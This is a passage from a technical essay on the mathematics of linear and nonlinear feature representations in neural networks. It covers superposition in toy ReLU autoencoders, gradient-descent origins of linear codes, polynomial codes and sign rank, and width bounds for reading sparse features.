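| 0, 1 | (−1, 1) |
| 1, 1 | (5, 3) |

The first coordinate is positive exactly when x_1 is on, and the second exactly when x_2 is on. An additive code would have (1, 1) in the last row instead of (5, 3), a difference of (4, 2). If each reader multiplies its own coordinate by 5, every reading has a cross-entropy of at most 0.007. With a weight of 10, the maximum falls to 0.00005. At any given weight, (5, 3) gives a lower loss than (1, 1) would, because it is further from both boundaries. If the readers returned the coordinates unchanged, the squared error for (5, 3) with targets of −1 and 1 would be 20.

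Whether this code counts as linear depends on the loss. Lee and colleagues propose calling a feature linearly represented if some weighted sum of h plus a constant predicts it with an average loss within a stated tolerance. The researcher chooses the loss. With classification error, both features are linearly represented even at a tolerance of zero. With squared error, if all four inputs are equally common, the best weighted sums leave 13 percent of the variance of x_1 and 3 percent of the variance of x_2 unexplained.

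### What gradient descent adds

Cross-entropy on hard labels does not single out the linear code, but the training method may. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue this for next-token prediction in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their model, a set of yes-or-no concepts determines each token. The context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". The model scores a token by the product f·g, where f is the hidden vector for the context and g is the output layer's weight vector for the token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The vectors f and g come from lookup tables, with a separate vector for each context and each token, so the encoder is unrestricted.

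They call a concept linear if switching it on always moves a vector in the same direction, whatever the values of the other concepts. The distance can vary under this definition, but if two concepts are linear and their directions differ, each must also move the vector by a constant distance, because switching both on must lead to the same point in either order. The four-point code does not meet the definition. Switching on x_1 moves h by (2, 0) when x_2 is off and by (6, 2) when x_2 is on, and the cosine between these steps is 0.95. For x_2, the steps are (0, 2) and (4, 4), with a cosine of 0.71.

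Their first theorem assumes that in every context that leaves gender open, the log-odds between a male token and its female counterpart are the same for all such pairs. Under softmax, these log-odds equal f·(g_male − g_female). The difference vectors for king/queen and man/woman therefore have the same dot product with f in each of these contexts, and can differ only in directions orthogonal to every such f. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues admit that it is strict for real language.

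Their second route starts from contexts that fix the concept. If the context requires a male word, the probability of every female word should be zero, and softmax can only approach this by making f·(g_male − g_female) ever larger. Many difference vectors achieve that, and gradient descent selects among them. Suppose the hidden vector is (1, 0) for the male context and (0, −1) for the female one, and write (a, b) for the difference vector of one word pair. The simplified loss that Jiang and colleagues use is then e^(−a) + e^(−b). Any (a, b) with both entries growing without limit brings it to zero. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

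a(t) = log(e^a(0) + t), b(t) = log(e^b(0) + t).

Two word pairs that start at (0, 3) and (3, 0) are perpendicular at first. By t = 10 the cosine between them is 0.94, and by t = 100 it is above 0.999. Both approach the direction (1, 1), which separates the two contexts with the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues prove this alignment in general for fixed hidden vectors. They also prove that if f and g train together and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the two contexts' hidden vectors aligns with the word differences too.

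These theorems establish less about the code than the paper's title suggests. The vectors that become parallel are the readers' weights. For the hidden vectors, the joint theorem has only two contexts and therefore only one difference, so it cannot show that a concept keeps the same direction across contexts. The loss is also a simplified part of next-token prediction.

In simulations, Jiang and colleagues trained the full model with cross-entropy on data from random networks of three to seven concepts, with as many hidden dimensions as concepts. The average cosine between the hidden-vector differences for the same concept was at least 0.97 in every case, even though the lookup tables allowed any arrangement. They also report reasonably linear representations with fewer hidden dimensions than concepts. This is good evidence that linear readers, cross-entropy and gradient descent together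 can produce a nearly linear code from an unrestricted encoder. It doesn't isolate the effect of the linear readers, because no comparison model had nonlinear ones.

In the language model LLaMA-2, the average change in the hidden vector between translations of the same sentence aligned better with directions in the output weights for matching concepts than with those for unrelated ones. The comparison used 27 concept directions, and the cosines for matching concepts were lower than in the simulations.

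### Inner layers

Lee and colleagues object that results of this kind cover only the last layer. The model of Jiang and colleagues contains one hidden vector and one linear map from it to the token scores, so the theorems do not apply to a layer whose output passes through further nonlinear layers. The evidence from trained models also fits poorly with the idea that the output map is the main cause of linear encoding. Lee and colleagues found that studies of language models mostly report the most accurate linear probes and the most effective linear interventions in the middle layers. For instance, Agarwal, Navani and Barez studied traits such as truthfulness and refusal in a 28-layer model and found that probes and interventions both worked best at layer 15. Several known nonlinear representations, such as a spiral for the numbers in two-digit addition, come from the last layer. Lee and colleagues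 list the reason for this pattern as an open problem.

The formula h = V⁺(y(x) − c) may partly explain why features are encoded linearly. The last layer has to be linear in the next-token log-odds that the output map computes from it. A trait like truthfulness need not be encoded linearly there unless the log-odds are linear in it. The formula doesn't explain linear encoding in an inner layer, because nothing outside the network specifies the targets, which are the next layer's weighted sums. Training determines these sums along with the code, and h is linear in them by definition.

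In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) avoid this difficulty by solving for how all layers train together. They use two yes-or-no concepts, shape and color, which determine both the inputs and the targets, apart from noise. Any function of two such concepts is the sum of a constant, a part for shape, a part for color and a part for their interaction. Only the interaction makes the shape direction differ between red and blue objects. Their measure of linearity, α, is the cosine between the shape directions for red and blue objects. If ν is the strength of the interaction part divided by that of the shape part, then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

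They first solve a network with one hidden layer and no activation functions, which trains on squared error with a penalty on large readout weights. At the end of training the hidden layer has

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x belongs to the inputs and ν_y to the targets. If the targets contain no interaction, as when one output reports shape and another reports color, the hidden layer becomes perfectly linear in the concepts even if the inputs are not. This agrees with the result for an unrestricted encoder. Otherwise the inputs matter too. If each of the four combinations of shape and color has its own perpendicular input direction (α = 0) and the targets have α = 0.6, the hidden layer ends at 0.33.

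With L hidden layers, assuming that the layers grow in step, arctanh α changes by equal amounts from the inputs to the last hidden layer. There it ends at

arctanh α = (arctanh α_x + L · arctanh α_y) / (L + 1).

With six hidden layers and the same inputs and targets, α rises from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.53 in the last. So linear targets influence layers far from the output, but the influence weakens with distance. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in small convolutional networks trained on pictures of colored shapes. Deeper networks had a more linear last layer, and within a network of depth 8 the later layers were more linear.

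The theory cannot explain the peak in the middle of language models, because equal steps can only rise throughout or fall throughout. Probe accuracy and α are different measures, though, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. A high α can also depend on when training stops. If the shape part is stronger than the interaction in inputs and targets combined, a network that starts from very small weights gets close to α = 1 and stays there for a long time before falling back to its final value.

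In these deep networks the encoder is again linear in the input by construction, and only the relation between inputs and concepts is nonlinear. The theory for networks with activation functions covers a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. With ReLU, and under some symmetry assumptions, the result can be nonlinear even when the targets have no interaction. The weighted sums that enter the ReLU reach α = 1 only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the shape part. As the interaction increasingly dominates the inputs, α approaches −1, and the direction that means "square" among red objects means "circle" among blue ones.

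## The activation function that follows the linear map

When the loss is squared error and the readouts only compute weighted sums, the best code is linear even if the encoder can compute any function. The readouts in the toy model also apply a ReLU to each weighted sum. With the same loss and unrestricted encoder, adding the ReLU can make the best code nonlinear.

### What a ReLU and a bias remove

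Elhage and colleagues tested a version of the toy model with 20 features in 5 dimensions, where each feature was 30 percent less important than the one before. Without the output ReLU, the network stored only the top five features at every sparsity. With the ReLU, it did the same when all features were always active. As p, the probability that a feature is active, fell, the network began to store extra features in opposite pairs, starting with the less important ones. At the lowest values of p, all the features shared dimensions, some pairs of directions had positive dot products, and negative biases appeared.

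The reason is easiest to see on inputs with a single active feature, which dominate the loss when features are rare (apart from empty inputs, which only penalise positive biases). If the active feature has value 1, the loss, added up over the choice of that feature, is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i·W_j + b_j)².

The first sum is the error on the active feature, and the second is the interference at all the other readers. The ReLU zeroes negative outputs, so negative dot products add nothing to the second sum. Without it, the second sum would contain the square of every dot product.

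Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has a dot product of −1/2. Suppose the features are equally important and the biases are zero. Without the ReLU, the squares of the six false readings of −1/2 add up to a loss of 1.5, more than the loss of 1 from dropping a feature. With the ReLU, all six become 0 and the loss is zero. The arrangement fails when several features are active. If all three have the same value, their directions cancel and h is 0, as it is for an empty input.

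In the pentagon, a negative bias removes the false readings of 0.31 at the neighbors but also lowers the correct reading. Longer directions partly make up for this. With ‖W_i‖² = 1.45 and biases of −0.45, the neighbors return 0 for every value of the active feature up to 1, and a value of 1 is still read as 1, because 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. But a value of 0.5 is read as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 is read as 0.

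For yes-or-no features, this correction introduces no error, because an active feature always has value 1. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it removes the error in the neighbors but introduces error in the active feature. Averaged over inputs with one active feature, the correction reduces the squared error from 0.064 to 0.032.

### Exact readings for active features only

These calculations all assume the toy model's linear encoder. An unrestricted encoder can take more advantage of the ReLU. Suppose there are 1,000 features, of which 5 are active. For exact readings from affine readers (a weighted sum plus a bias), h must satisfy 1,000 equations, one for each feature. With ReLU readers, it must satisfy

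w_i·h + b_i = x_i for the 5 active features,

w_i·h + b_i ≤ 0 for the other 995.

The inequalities still restrict h, but much less than equations would. They also weaken the additivity test. With exact affine readers, every reader's weighted sum of the gap had to be zero. Now a reader's weighted sum can be any negative number when its feature is inactive, so its weighted sum of the gap can be nonzero.

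The pentagon can be repaired in this way. Let u_i be the pentagon's unit vectors. Send a single active feature with value x to

h = (1 + 2x) u_i,

send the empty input to h = 0, and let reader i compute ReLU((u_i·h − 1)/2). The reader of the active feature returns exactly x. At a neighbor, the weighted sum is at most (3 × 0.31 − 1)/2, which is slightly below zero, so the ReLU returns 0. All five features are now readable without error, one at a time. The encoder adds a fixed offset as soon as a feature becomes active, and the readers' biases subtract this offset again, so removing the interference no longer shrinks the signal.

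The offset makes the code nonlinear. Doubling x from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the length of h only from 1.4 to 1.8, whereas a linear code would double it.

No linear code can match this in two dimensions. With h = x_i W_i, reader i is exact at every value of x_i only if w_i·W_i = 1 and b_i = 0. It then outputs zero for every other feature only if their directions all have a dot product with w_i of zero or less. So for each feature, some line through the origin must have that feature's direction on one side and all the others on the line or across it. The two neighbors of any direction are then at least 180 degrees apart, measured across that direction. Adding up these angles for all n directions counts the full circle twice, or 720 degrees, so n can be at most 4.

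### Keeping only the larger feature

Exact readout is often impossible, and the ReLU then changes which errors add least to the loss. Suppose two features share one hidden dimension h and are read by ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Each feature is active with probability p, and its value when active is uniform between 0 and 1. The linear code for these readouts stores the features in opposite directions, h = x_1 − x_2, and causes errors only when both are active. If their values are a and b, with a > b, the readouts return a − b for the larger feature and 0 for the smaller. Both are too low by b, so the total squared error is 2b².

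An unrestricted encoder can do better by ignoring the smaller feature:

h = x_1 if x_1 ≥ x_2, and h = −x_2 otherwise.

The readers then recover the larger feature exactly, leaving only an error of b² on the smaller one. No other code gives a lower error with these readers, because the second reader returns 0 for any positive h, so the error is at least x_2², and for any negative h the error is at least x_1².

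The average of b², the square of the smaller of two such values, is 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the average loss is p²/3 for the linear code and p²/6 for the keep-the-larger code. Storing one feature perfectly and returning the average value of the other gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, which is also in the table.

| p | One feature stored | Linear code, x_1 − x_2 | Only the larger kept |
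|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 | 0.000017 |

Stretching the linear code slightly to compensate for the cancellation helps very little. At p = 0.5, the best stretch is 10 percent, which lowers the loss by 2.5 percent.

The nonlinear code halves the error at every p, but the error becomes negligible as p falls. At p = 0.5, the linear code leaves 40 percent of the features' variance unexplained and the nonlinear code leaves 20 percent. At p = 0.01, the figures are 0.5 and 0.25 percent. Almost all of the benefit of superposition in the last row comes from storing the second feature at all, which the linear code already does.

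The earlier derivation fails here because the ReLU changes the shape formed by the possible readings. Without a ReLU, they form a flat surface, and finding the nearest point on a flat surface is a linear operation (plus a constant). With one hidden number and these two ReLU readers, they form an L made of the two positive axes. The nearest point on the L to (0.8, 0.5) is (0.8, 0), and the nearest point to (0.5, 0.8) is (0, 0.8). Crossing the diagonal between (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) switches the best h from a value whose readings lie on one arm of the L to a value whose readings lie on the other.

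This jump is a problem for a real encoder, since an ordinary network computes a continuous function. But it can get part of the benefit without a jump. Write d = x_1 − x_2, and let c be K·d, cut off where it would leave the range from −(x_1 + x_2) to x_1 + x_2. The code

h = (d + c)/2

is the linear code when K = 1 and approaches the keep-the-larger code as K grows. It always reads a single active feature exactly. Its average cost is

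(p²/6) · (1 + 2/(K + 1)).

At K = 3 this equals p²/4, which is half of the possible saving. For the values 0.8 and 0.5, the linear code gives h = 0.3, the code with K = 3 gives 0.6, and the keep-the-larger code gives 0.8. Three ReLU neurons in the encoder can compute it:

h = ½ReLU((K+1)x_1 − (K−1)x_2) − ½ReLU((K−1)x_1 − (K+1)x_2) − ReLU(x_2).

The loss starts to fall as soon as K rises above 1, so the linear code is not even a local minimum here for an encoder that can express the alternatives. Gradient descent would begin to move away from it. How far it would get is less certain, because the slope of the loss is proportional to p² and is therefore very small when features are rare.

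### The polynomial code

In the examples so far, a feature's value still moves h in a direction specific to that feature. ReLU readers do not require even that. Take five features and three hidden dimensions, and give reader t the weights (1, t, t²), for t = 1 to 5, with no bias. The weighted sum of reader t is then

h_1 + h_2 t + h_3 t²,

which is the value at t of a polynomial whose coefficients are the entries of h. To store feature 3 at value 0.6, use the polynomial 0.6 − (t − 3)². Multiplied out, this is −8.4 + 6t − t², so h = (−8.4, 6, −1). The five weighted sums are −3.4, −0.4, 0.6, −0.4 and −3.4, and the ReLUs turn them into 0, 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.

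Feature i at value x has the code (x − i², 2i, −1), and the empty input can have h = 0. Raising x by 0.1 raises the first coordinate by 0.1, whichever feature is active, so all five features' values move h along the same direction, (1, 0, 0). The features differ in where h starts. A researcher who estimated each feature's direction from the change in h as its value rose would find the same direction five times. Adding that direction to h could not select a feature, because it raises every reader's weighted sum by the same amount.

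However, a linear code does this job equally well. The polynomial x(1 − (t − i)²) equals x at t = i and is zero or less at every other whole number. Its coefficients are x times the fixed vector W_i = (1 − i², 2i, −1). Feature 3 at 0.6 is encoded as (−4.8, 3.6, −0.6), and the same readers produce weighted sums of −1.8, 0, 0.6, 0 and −1.8. When only one feature is active at a time, three dimensions are enough for any number of features with either code, so exact reading does not favor either one.

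That changes when two or more features can be active together. In a linear code, reader i must return x_i correctly whatever values the other features take, so w_i·W_j must be zero for every j ≠ i. The same condition applies to affine readers and requires at least as many dimensions as features, so the ReLU doesn't reduce the number of dimensions needed.

A nonlinear code with at most k active features needs only 2k + 1 dimensions, regardless of n. Give reader t the weights (1, t, t², …, t^(2k)), and let h contain the coefficients of

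P(t) = Q(t) − M · Π (t − i)²,

where the product runs over the active features and Q is the polynomial of degree at most k − 1 that passes through their values. At an active feature the product is zero, so P equals the feature's value. At every other whole number the product is at least 1, and a large enough M makes P negative there. M = k is always enough for values between 0 and 1.

For instance, let features 2 and 4 have the values 0.6 and 0.8. With k = 2 and M = 1,

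P(t) = 0.4 + 0.1t − (t − 2)²(t − 4)²,

which gives h = (−63.6, 96.1, −52, 12, −1). The first five weighted sums are −8.5, 0.6, −0.3, 0.8 and −8.1. The same five numbers would do if there were 1,000 features, because the polynomial is negative at all the remaining whole numbers.

### The sigmoid bottleneck and sign rank

The closest published result concerns classifiers that can assign several labels to one input. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) study an output layer with n labels and m hidden dimensions, where m is much smaller than n. The layer computes a weighted sum for each label, and a sigmoid maps that sum to a probability. The classifier assigns the label if the sum is positive. Their theory makes no assumption about the encoder.

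Most combinations of labels are then impossible to produce, no matter what h is. By a formula of Thomas Cover's from 1965, n readers in m dimensions can produce

2 · Σ_{j=0}^{m−1} C(n−1, j)

on/off patterns if they have no biases and no m of them have linearly dependent weights. (C(n−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n − 1.) Five readers in two dimensions can produce only 10 of the 32 patterns. The limit matters in practice. Grivas and colleagues trained a classifier with 50 hidden dimensions to assign 8,921 medical codes to clinical notes, and it could not output a combination of seven codes that belonged to one of the test notes.

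They prove that this limit does not apply to sparse combinations. With 2k + 1 dimensions, suitable readers can produce every pattern with at most k active labels, for any n. The idea is to count sign changes. With the labels in a row, k active ones create at most 2k changes between "off" and "on", and a polynomial of degree 2k can change sign that many times. Their theorem covers any table of weights in which all the determinants of size 2k + 1, with the rows in order, are nonzero and have the same sign. The weights (1, t, …, t^(2k)) have this property. For their own layer, they use sines and cosines instead of powers because computers can evaluate them quickly. The theorem concerns only signs, but the polynomial code also returns the exact active values, which a ReLU reader needs.

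Mathematicians study the same question under the name *sign rank*. The sign rank of a table of plus and minus signs is the smallest rank of any table of real numbers with those signs. Here, it is the smallest number of hidden dimensions from which readers without biases can produce the patterns. Grivas and colleagues note that their construction shows the sign rank is at most 2k + 1 when each pattern has at most k plus signs, and they cite related 1985 work by Alon, Frankl and Rödl. In 2020, Chanpuriya and colleagues used a similar construction to represent networks in which each node has at most k links.

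These results show that suitable hidden vectors exist, but not that training finds them. Grivas and colleagues provide some evidence on training. They fixed the sine and cosine weights in advance and let the rest of the classifier adapt to them. They also added trainable dimensions, because the fixed ones alone left some patterns with very small regions of hidden space. On a task with 20,000 possible subject headings for biomedical abstracts, this layer with 100 trainable dimensions had a higher F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) than an ordinary layer with 200, with about half as many trainable weights. But with k = 50 it also had 101 fixed dimensions, so the two hidden layers were almost equally wide. The experiments measured only predictions, so they don't show whether the encoder learned a linear or a nonlinear code for the labels.

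### What the polynomial code costs

The polynomial code is extremely sensitive to error. With 1,000 features and k = 2, the last reader multiplies the fifth coordinate of h by 1,000⁴, or a trillion, so an error of 10⁻¹² in that coordinate shifts its weighted sum by 1. Networks often compute with 16-bit numbers, which have at most about three significant digits. The margins are also small compared with the length of the hidden vector. In the example with features 2 and 4, the vector has a length of 127, but the reader for feature 3 stays off by a margin of only 0.3.

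Sines and cosines avoid the enormous weights but still leave small margins. Grivas and colleagues measured the largest ball that fits into each pattern's region of hidden space. The balls shrank as the number of labels grew, and for k = 3 and above some were smaller than their solver's precision of 10⁻⁸. Adding 16 dimensions with random weights made the regions larger. The number of dimensions a code needs for comfortable margins depends on k and n.

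Another drawback is that the code must be discontinuous if ReLU readers are to read it exactly when m is less than n. To see why, suppose that k is at least 2, that features can take any value between 0 and 1, and that a continuous code is read exactly. Start with only feature i active, then raise feature j gradually from zero. While x_j is positive, the weighted sum of reader j equals x_j. By continuity, the sum must be exactly 0 when x_j is 0, even though the ReLU would also output 0 for any negative sum. The same holds for every other inactive feature, so on inputs with one active feature, the weighted sums are already correct before the ReLU. Those inputs span all n directions of feature space, so affine readers can match them all only if m is at least n.

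So if features can increase gradually from zero and two of them can be active together, a continuous code cannot both store them in superposition and let them be read exactly. A network could approximate the polynomial code with a steep encoder that misreads very weak features. Squared error would hardly penalise this, because an active feature in the toy data has a value below 0.01 only 1 percent of the time. But training would still have to find this steep encoder, and its steepness makes the code fragile. Yes-or-no features avoid the problem because they have no small nonzero values.

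### Other activation functions in the toy model

These arguments depend on the ReLU returning zero for a whole range of weighted sums. If the activation function never gives the same output for two different inputs, as with the cube or tanh, an exact reading of x_i fixes the weighted sum whether or not the feature is active, and there are n equations again. For example, if the reader cubes its weighted sum, the sum must equal the cube root of x_i, so a value of 0.5 requires a sum of 0.79. The weighted sums of h are then linear in the cube roots of the features, much as cross-entropy made them linear in log-odds.

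With a linear encoder, a cubic activation still makes superposition worthwhile, because it reduces interference of 0.1 to 0.001 while leaving a reading of 1 unchanged. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyses the toy model with the activation function s^r, where r is odd, without biases and with feature values equally likely to be positive or negative. The benefit is measured as the reduction in loss compared with always returning zero. If each feature is active with probability p and the model has m dimensions, the best reduction with a linear output, or with perpendicular directions, is proportional to p·m. With the power r, it is proportional to p·m^r when there are more than m^r features and p is below about m^(−r). For a cube and ten dimensions, the reduction therefore scales as 1,000p instead of 10p, up to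 constants that the theorem does not specify.

Part of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's proof uses the fact that the cube of a weighted sum of m numbers is a weighted sum of their m³ triple products. A cubing reader of h is therefore a linear reader of a much longer vector, which can hold correspondingly more features. They checked the prediction numerically with 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions, and it held at small p. At larger p, their upper and lower bounds no longer meet. Superposition with a ReLU depends on deleting negative readings, but superposition in this model cannot, because positive and negative interference are equally common.

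In 2022, the Redwood researchers noticed that the toy model's phase diagrams differ between activation functions. These diagrams show whether a feature gets its own dimension, shares one or is not stored, as its importance and sparsity vary. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* compares the diagrams for ReLU, the square and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), with six features in three or five dimensions. In Redwood's model, which computes with its features instead of recovering them, the three diagrams have the same general shape. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues has an additional large region in which a feature uses about half a dimension, presumably because it shares that dimension with a feature pointing the opposite way. The choice of task therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice among these three functions.

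The Redwood researchers solved their model exactly for the square activation function. Their result depends on the kurtosis of the feature values, which measures how much of the variation comes from rare, large values. Superposition can be optimal only if the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. For a feature that is active with probability p and, when active, takes values spread evenly between −1 and 1, the kurtosis is 1.8/p, so superposition can be optimal only when p is below 0.6.

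The threshold for the ReLU model is similar in the smallest case. Two equally important features in one dimension give a loss of p²/3 if the model stores them as an opposite pair, and p/3 − p²/4 if it stores only one and uses a bias to return the other's mean. The pair is therefore better when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly without biases and found another solution, which Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. When both features are common and important, the two weights become nearly equal, at about 1/√2, and both outputs are the average of the two features. This "confused feature" solution also has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. A model with a bias could do equally well by storing only one feature, so the solution has an advantage only because the calculation leaves biases out.

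A model with an output ReLU does not always learn a code that depends on the ReLU. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained ReLU autoencoders on correlated features, including the names of the months, whose correlations form a circle. With twelve features and fewer than six hidden dimensions, the model kept the circular arrangement that principal component analysis would give. From six dimensions on, it switched to pairing features in opposite directions and used the ReLU to remove the negative interference. At twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction. The paper calls the circular arrangement linear superposition and the opposite pairs nonlinear superposition. These names describe the decoding, since the encoder is linear in both cases.

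Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the hidden layer, in the variant where the network made as little use of it as possible. A hidden neuron then cannot store two features as opposite values, because its output is never negative. They trained this variant with ten features and five neurons, 1,000 times at each sparsity, and kept the best result. Each neuron represented one feature when p was 0.5 or more. When p was 0.04 or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs.

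In a further variant, the network uses the hidden ReLU to compute the absolute values of features that range from −1 to 1, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The encoder is h = ReLU(Wx), so an input with one active feature gives x·ReLU(W_i) when x is positive and |x|·ReLU(−W_i) when x is negative. The code is nonlinear in x, but each feature has one fixed direction for its positive part and another for its negative part. Elhage and colleagues suggest treating the two parts as separate features for this reason. Even then, the code need not be additive when several features are active, because positive and negative contributions to the same neuron can cancel before the ReLU.

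## Sparsity and the number of features active together

The toy model's ReLU readers make most of their errors when several features are active at once. Sparsity affects how often this happens, through p, and how many features then interfere with a reading, through k.

### Expanding the loss

Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active. Any particular set of j features is active, with all others inactive, with probability p^j (1 − p)^(n−j). The average loss is therefore

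L = (1 − p)^n L_0 + p(1 − p)^(n−1) L_1 + p²(1 − p)^(n−2) L_2 + … + p^n L_n,

where L_j is the loss added up over all sets of j features and averaged over their values. L_0 only penalises positive biases. L_1 contains the error on a lone active feature and its interference at the other readers. Errors that active features cause in each other's readings begin with L_2. If n stays fixed and p approaches zero, each weight becomes smaller than the one before it by a factor of about p, so L_1 decides which directions are best.

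Inputs with one active feature outnumber inputs with two or more only if the average number of active features, np, is small, so how small p must be depends on n. Inputs with two active features are (n − 1)p / (2(1 − p)) times as common as inputs with one. For five features at p = 0.1, this ratio is 0.22. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with 400 features, where the ratio is 2 at p = 0.01. At that p, 7 percent of inputs have exactly one active feature and 91 percent have at least two.

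The arrangement of the directions can make up for a large n. In an opposite pair, only the partner interferes with a reading, and it is active with probability p regardless of how many other features there are. Elhage and colleagues note that features often form small groups like this, which makes L_1 more important than a count of the inputs suggests. If all the directions overlap a little, every active feature adds to the error in every reading, so the error depends on k.

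### Two features in one dimension

The code h = x_1 − x_2 for two independent yes-or-no features shows why sparsity helps ReLU readers but not affine ones. The ReLU readers fail only when both features are on. Shi and colleagues divide this error, p², by each feature's variance, p(1 − p), to get the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

For an affine reader, the best possible R² is the squared correlation between x_1 and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so R² = 1/2 at every p. The best reader returns p + h/2. This is about 1/2 instead of 1 when only feature 1 is on, and about −1/2 instead of 0 when only feature 2 is on, so its errors occur mainly on one-feature inputs. As p falls, these inputs become rare at the same rate as the feature itself, so the ratio of error to variance doesn't change.

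| p | R² with ReLU | R² of the best affine reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Above p = 1/3, the affine reader is better. The same threshold applies to whether sharing the dimension reduces the error. Storing one feature and returning the other's mean gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p), while the shared code with ReLU readers gives 2p², which is smaller only if p is below 1/3.

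Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent. In this example, a linear probe would explain half the variance of a feature that a single ReLU neuron reads correctly 99.99 percent of the time at p = 0.01.

The affine limit of one half generalises to m/n for n independent features of equal variance in m dimensions. Affine readers explain at most this share of the total variance, whatever the sparsity. This follows from the error (n − m)(p/3 − p²/4) that the best flat surface leaves in the toy data.

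### Three directions at 120 degrees

In the triangle of three directions 120 degrees apart, ReLU readers are exact when a single feature is active. If only features 1 and 2 are active, with values a and b, their weighted sums are a − b/2 and b − a/2, so each sum is too low by half the other feature's value. If all three features have equal values, their vectors cancel, so every reader gives the same output as when no feature is active.

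Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the collision with colors. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same hidden vector, because adding the same amount to all three colors does not change h. But if at most two of the colors are present, h determines both values. Writing r_i for the weighted sum W_i·h, the formula

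x_i = (2/3)(r_i − the smallest of r_1, r_2 and r_3)

recovers all three values exactly. A single reader cannot compute it, since finding the smallest sum requires a comparison between them. With two active features, the information is therefore present in h but not available in a single step.

One could instead give feature 1 a dimension of its own and store features 2 and 3 as an opposite pair. Both arrangements give zero error when only one feature is on, so L_1 is zero for each, and the choice between them depends on inputs with more than one feature on. With yes-or-no features and no biases, the triangle has a total error of 1/2 for each of the three pairs of features, so L_2 is 1.5. The other arrangement has an error of 2 when features 2 and 3 are on together and none for the other pairs, so L_2 is 2. Including inputs with all three features on, the average loss is 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for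 the triangle and 2p² for the other arrangement. The triangle is better when p is below 1/3.

### Reading every combination of k features

Instead of using probabilities, Garg and colleagues require linear accessibility on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. For a linear code and a fixed error ε, a width m of order k² log n is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) · log(n/k) is necessary.

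The proof that k² log n is enough uses random directions whose entries are all +1/√m or −1/√m. Each direction has length 1, and the product of two different directions is an average of m random signs, so it is rarely much larger than 1/√m. A width of

(2/μ²)(2 log n + log(1/δ))

keeps all the products below μ with probability at least 1 − δ. Each reading then has interference of at most kμ, and choosing μ = ε/k keeps it below ε. The square of k appears because μ must shrink in proportion to 1/k and the width grows as 1/μ².

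The proof of the lower bound uses the n-by-n table of products r_i·W_j between probe vectors and feature directions, which has rank at most m and diagonal entries close to 1. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to every group of about n/(4k) features and show that if m is too small, each group contains two features that interfere by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem limits how many connections a network can have without containing a large fully connected group. It implies that there are enough interfering pairs for some probe to receive interference above ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so when those k features are on and the probe's own feature is off, the total interference exceeds ε and violates the accuracy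 requirement.

Nonlinear decoding needs much less width. Classical results in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, show that a linear code needs a width of only order k log(n/k). The decoder picks the list x with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that could have produced h. For suitable directions, this exactly recovers every list with at most k active features.

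For k = 10 and n = 1,000,000, using natural logarithms, the expressions for linear reading give about 1,400 (sufficient) and 500 (necessary), and the one for compressed sensing gives about 115. These expressions omit constants and the dependence on ε, so the values are not actual widths. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/2, the formula for random directions gives about 570,000 dimensions, more than half the number of features. The expressions are more useful for comparing how width grows with k. Doubling k roughly quadruples the width for linear reading but only doubles it for compressed sensing.

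### What the bound assumes about the encoder

Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to readouts with a bias and an increasing activation function. Here the features are binary, and each readout only has to be positive exactly when its feature is on. An increasing activation cannot make an inseparable feature separable, so the same argument applies with a threshold in place of ε, and the required width is again of order (k²/log k) · log(n/k).

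This result also assumes a linear code. In the proof, k features each push one reader in the same direction, and the pushes add up when all k are active. An unrestricted encoder could represent that combination with a hidden vector other than the sum of the features' individual vectors. The polynomial code, for example, lets ReLU readers recover any k active features from 2k + 1 dimensions.

Even affine readers need less width if the encoder is unrestricted. To see this, give reader i the weights W_i and no bias, and let the encoder choose h freely for each input. Consider any list u for which u_1W_1 + … + u_nW_n = 0. The readings W_i·h then satisfy Σ u_i(W_i·h) = 0 for every h. If all readings are within ε of x, it follows that

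Σ u_i x_i ≤ ε Σ |u_i|.

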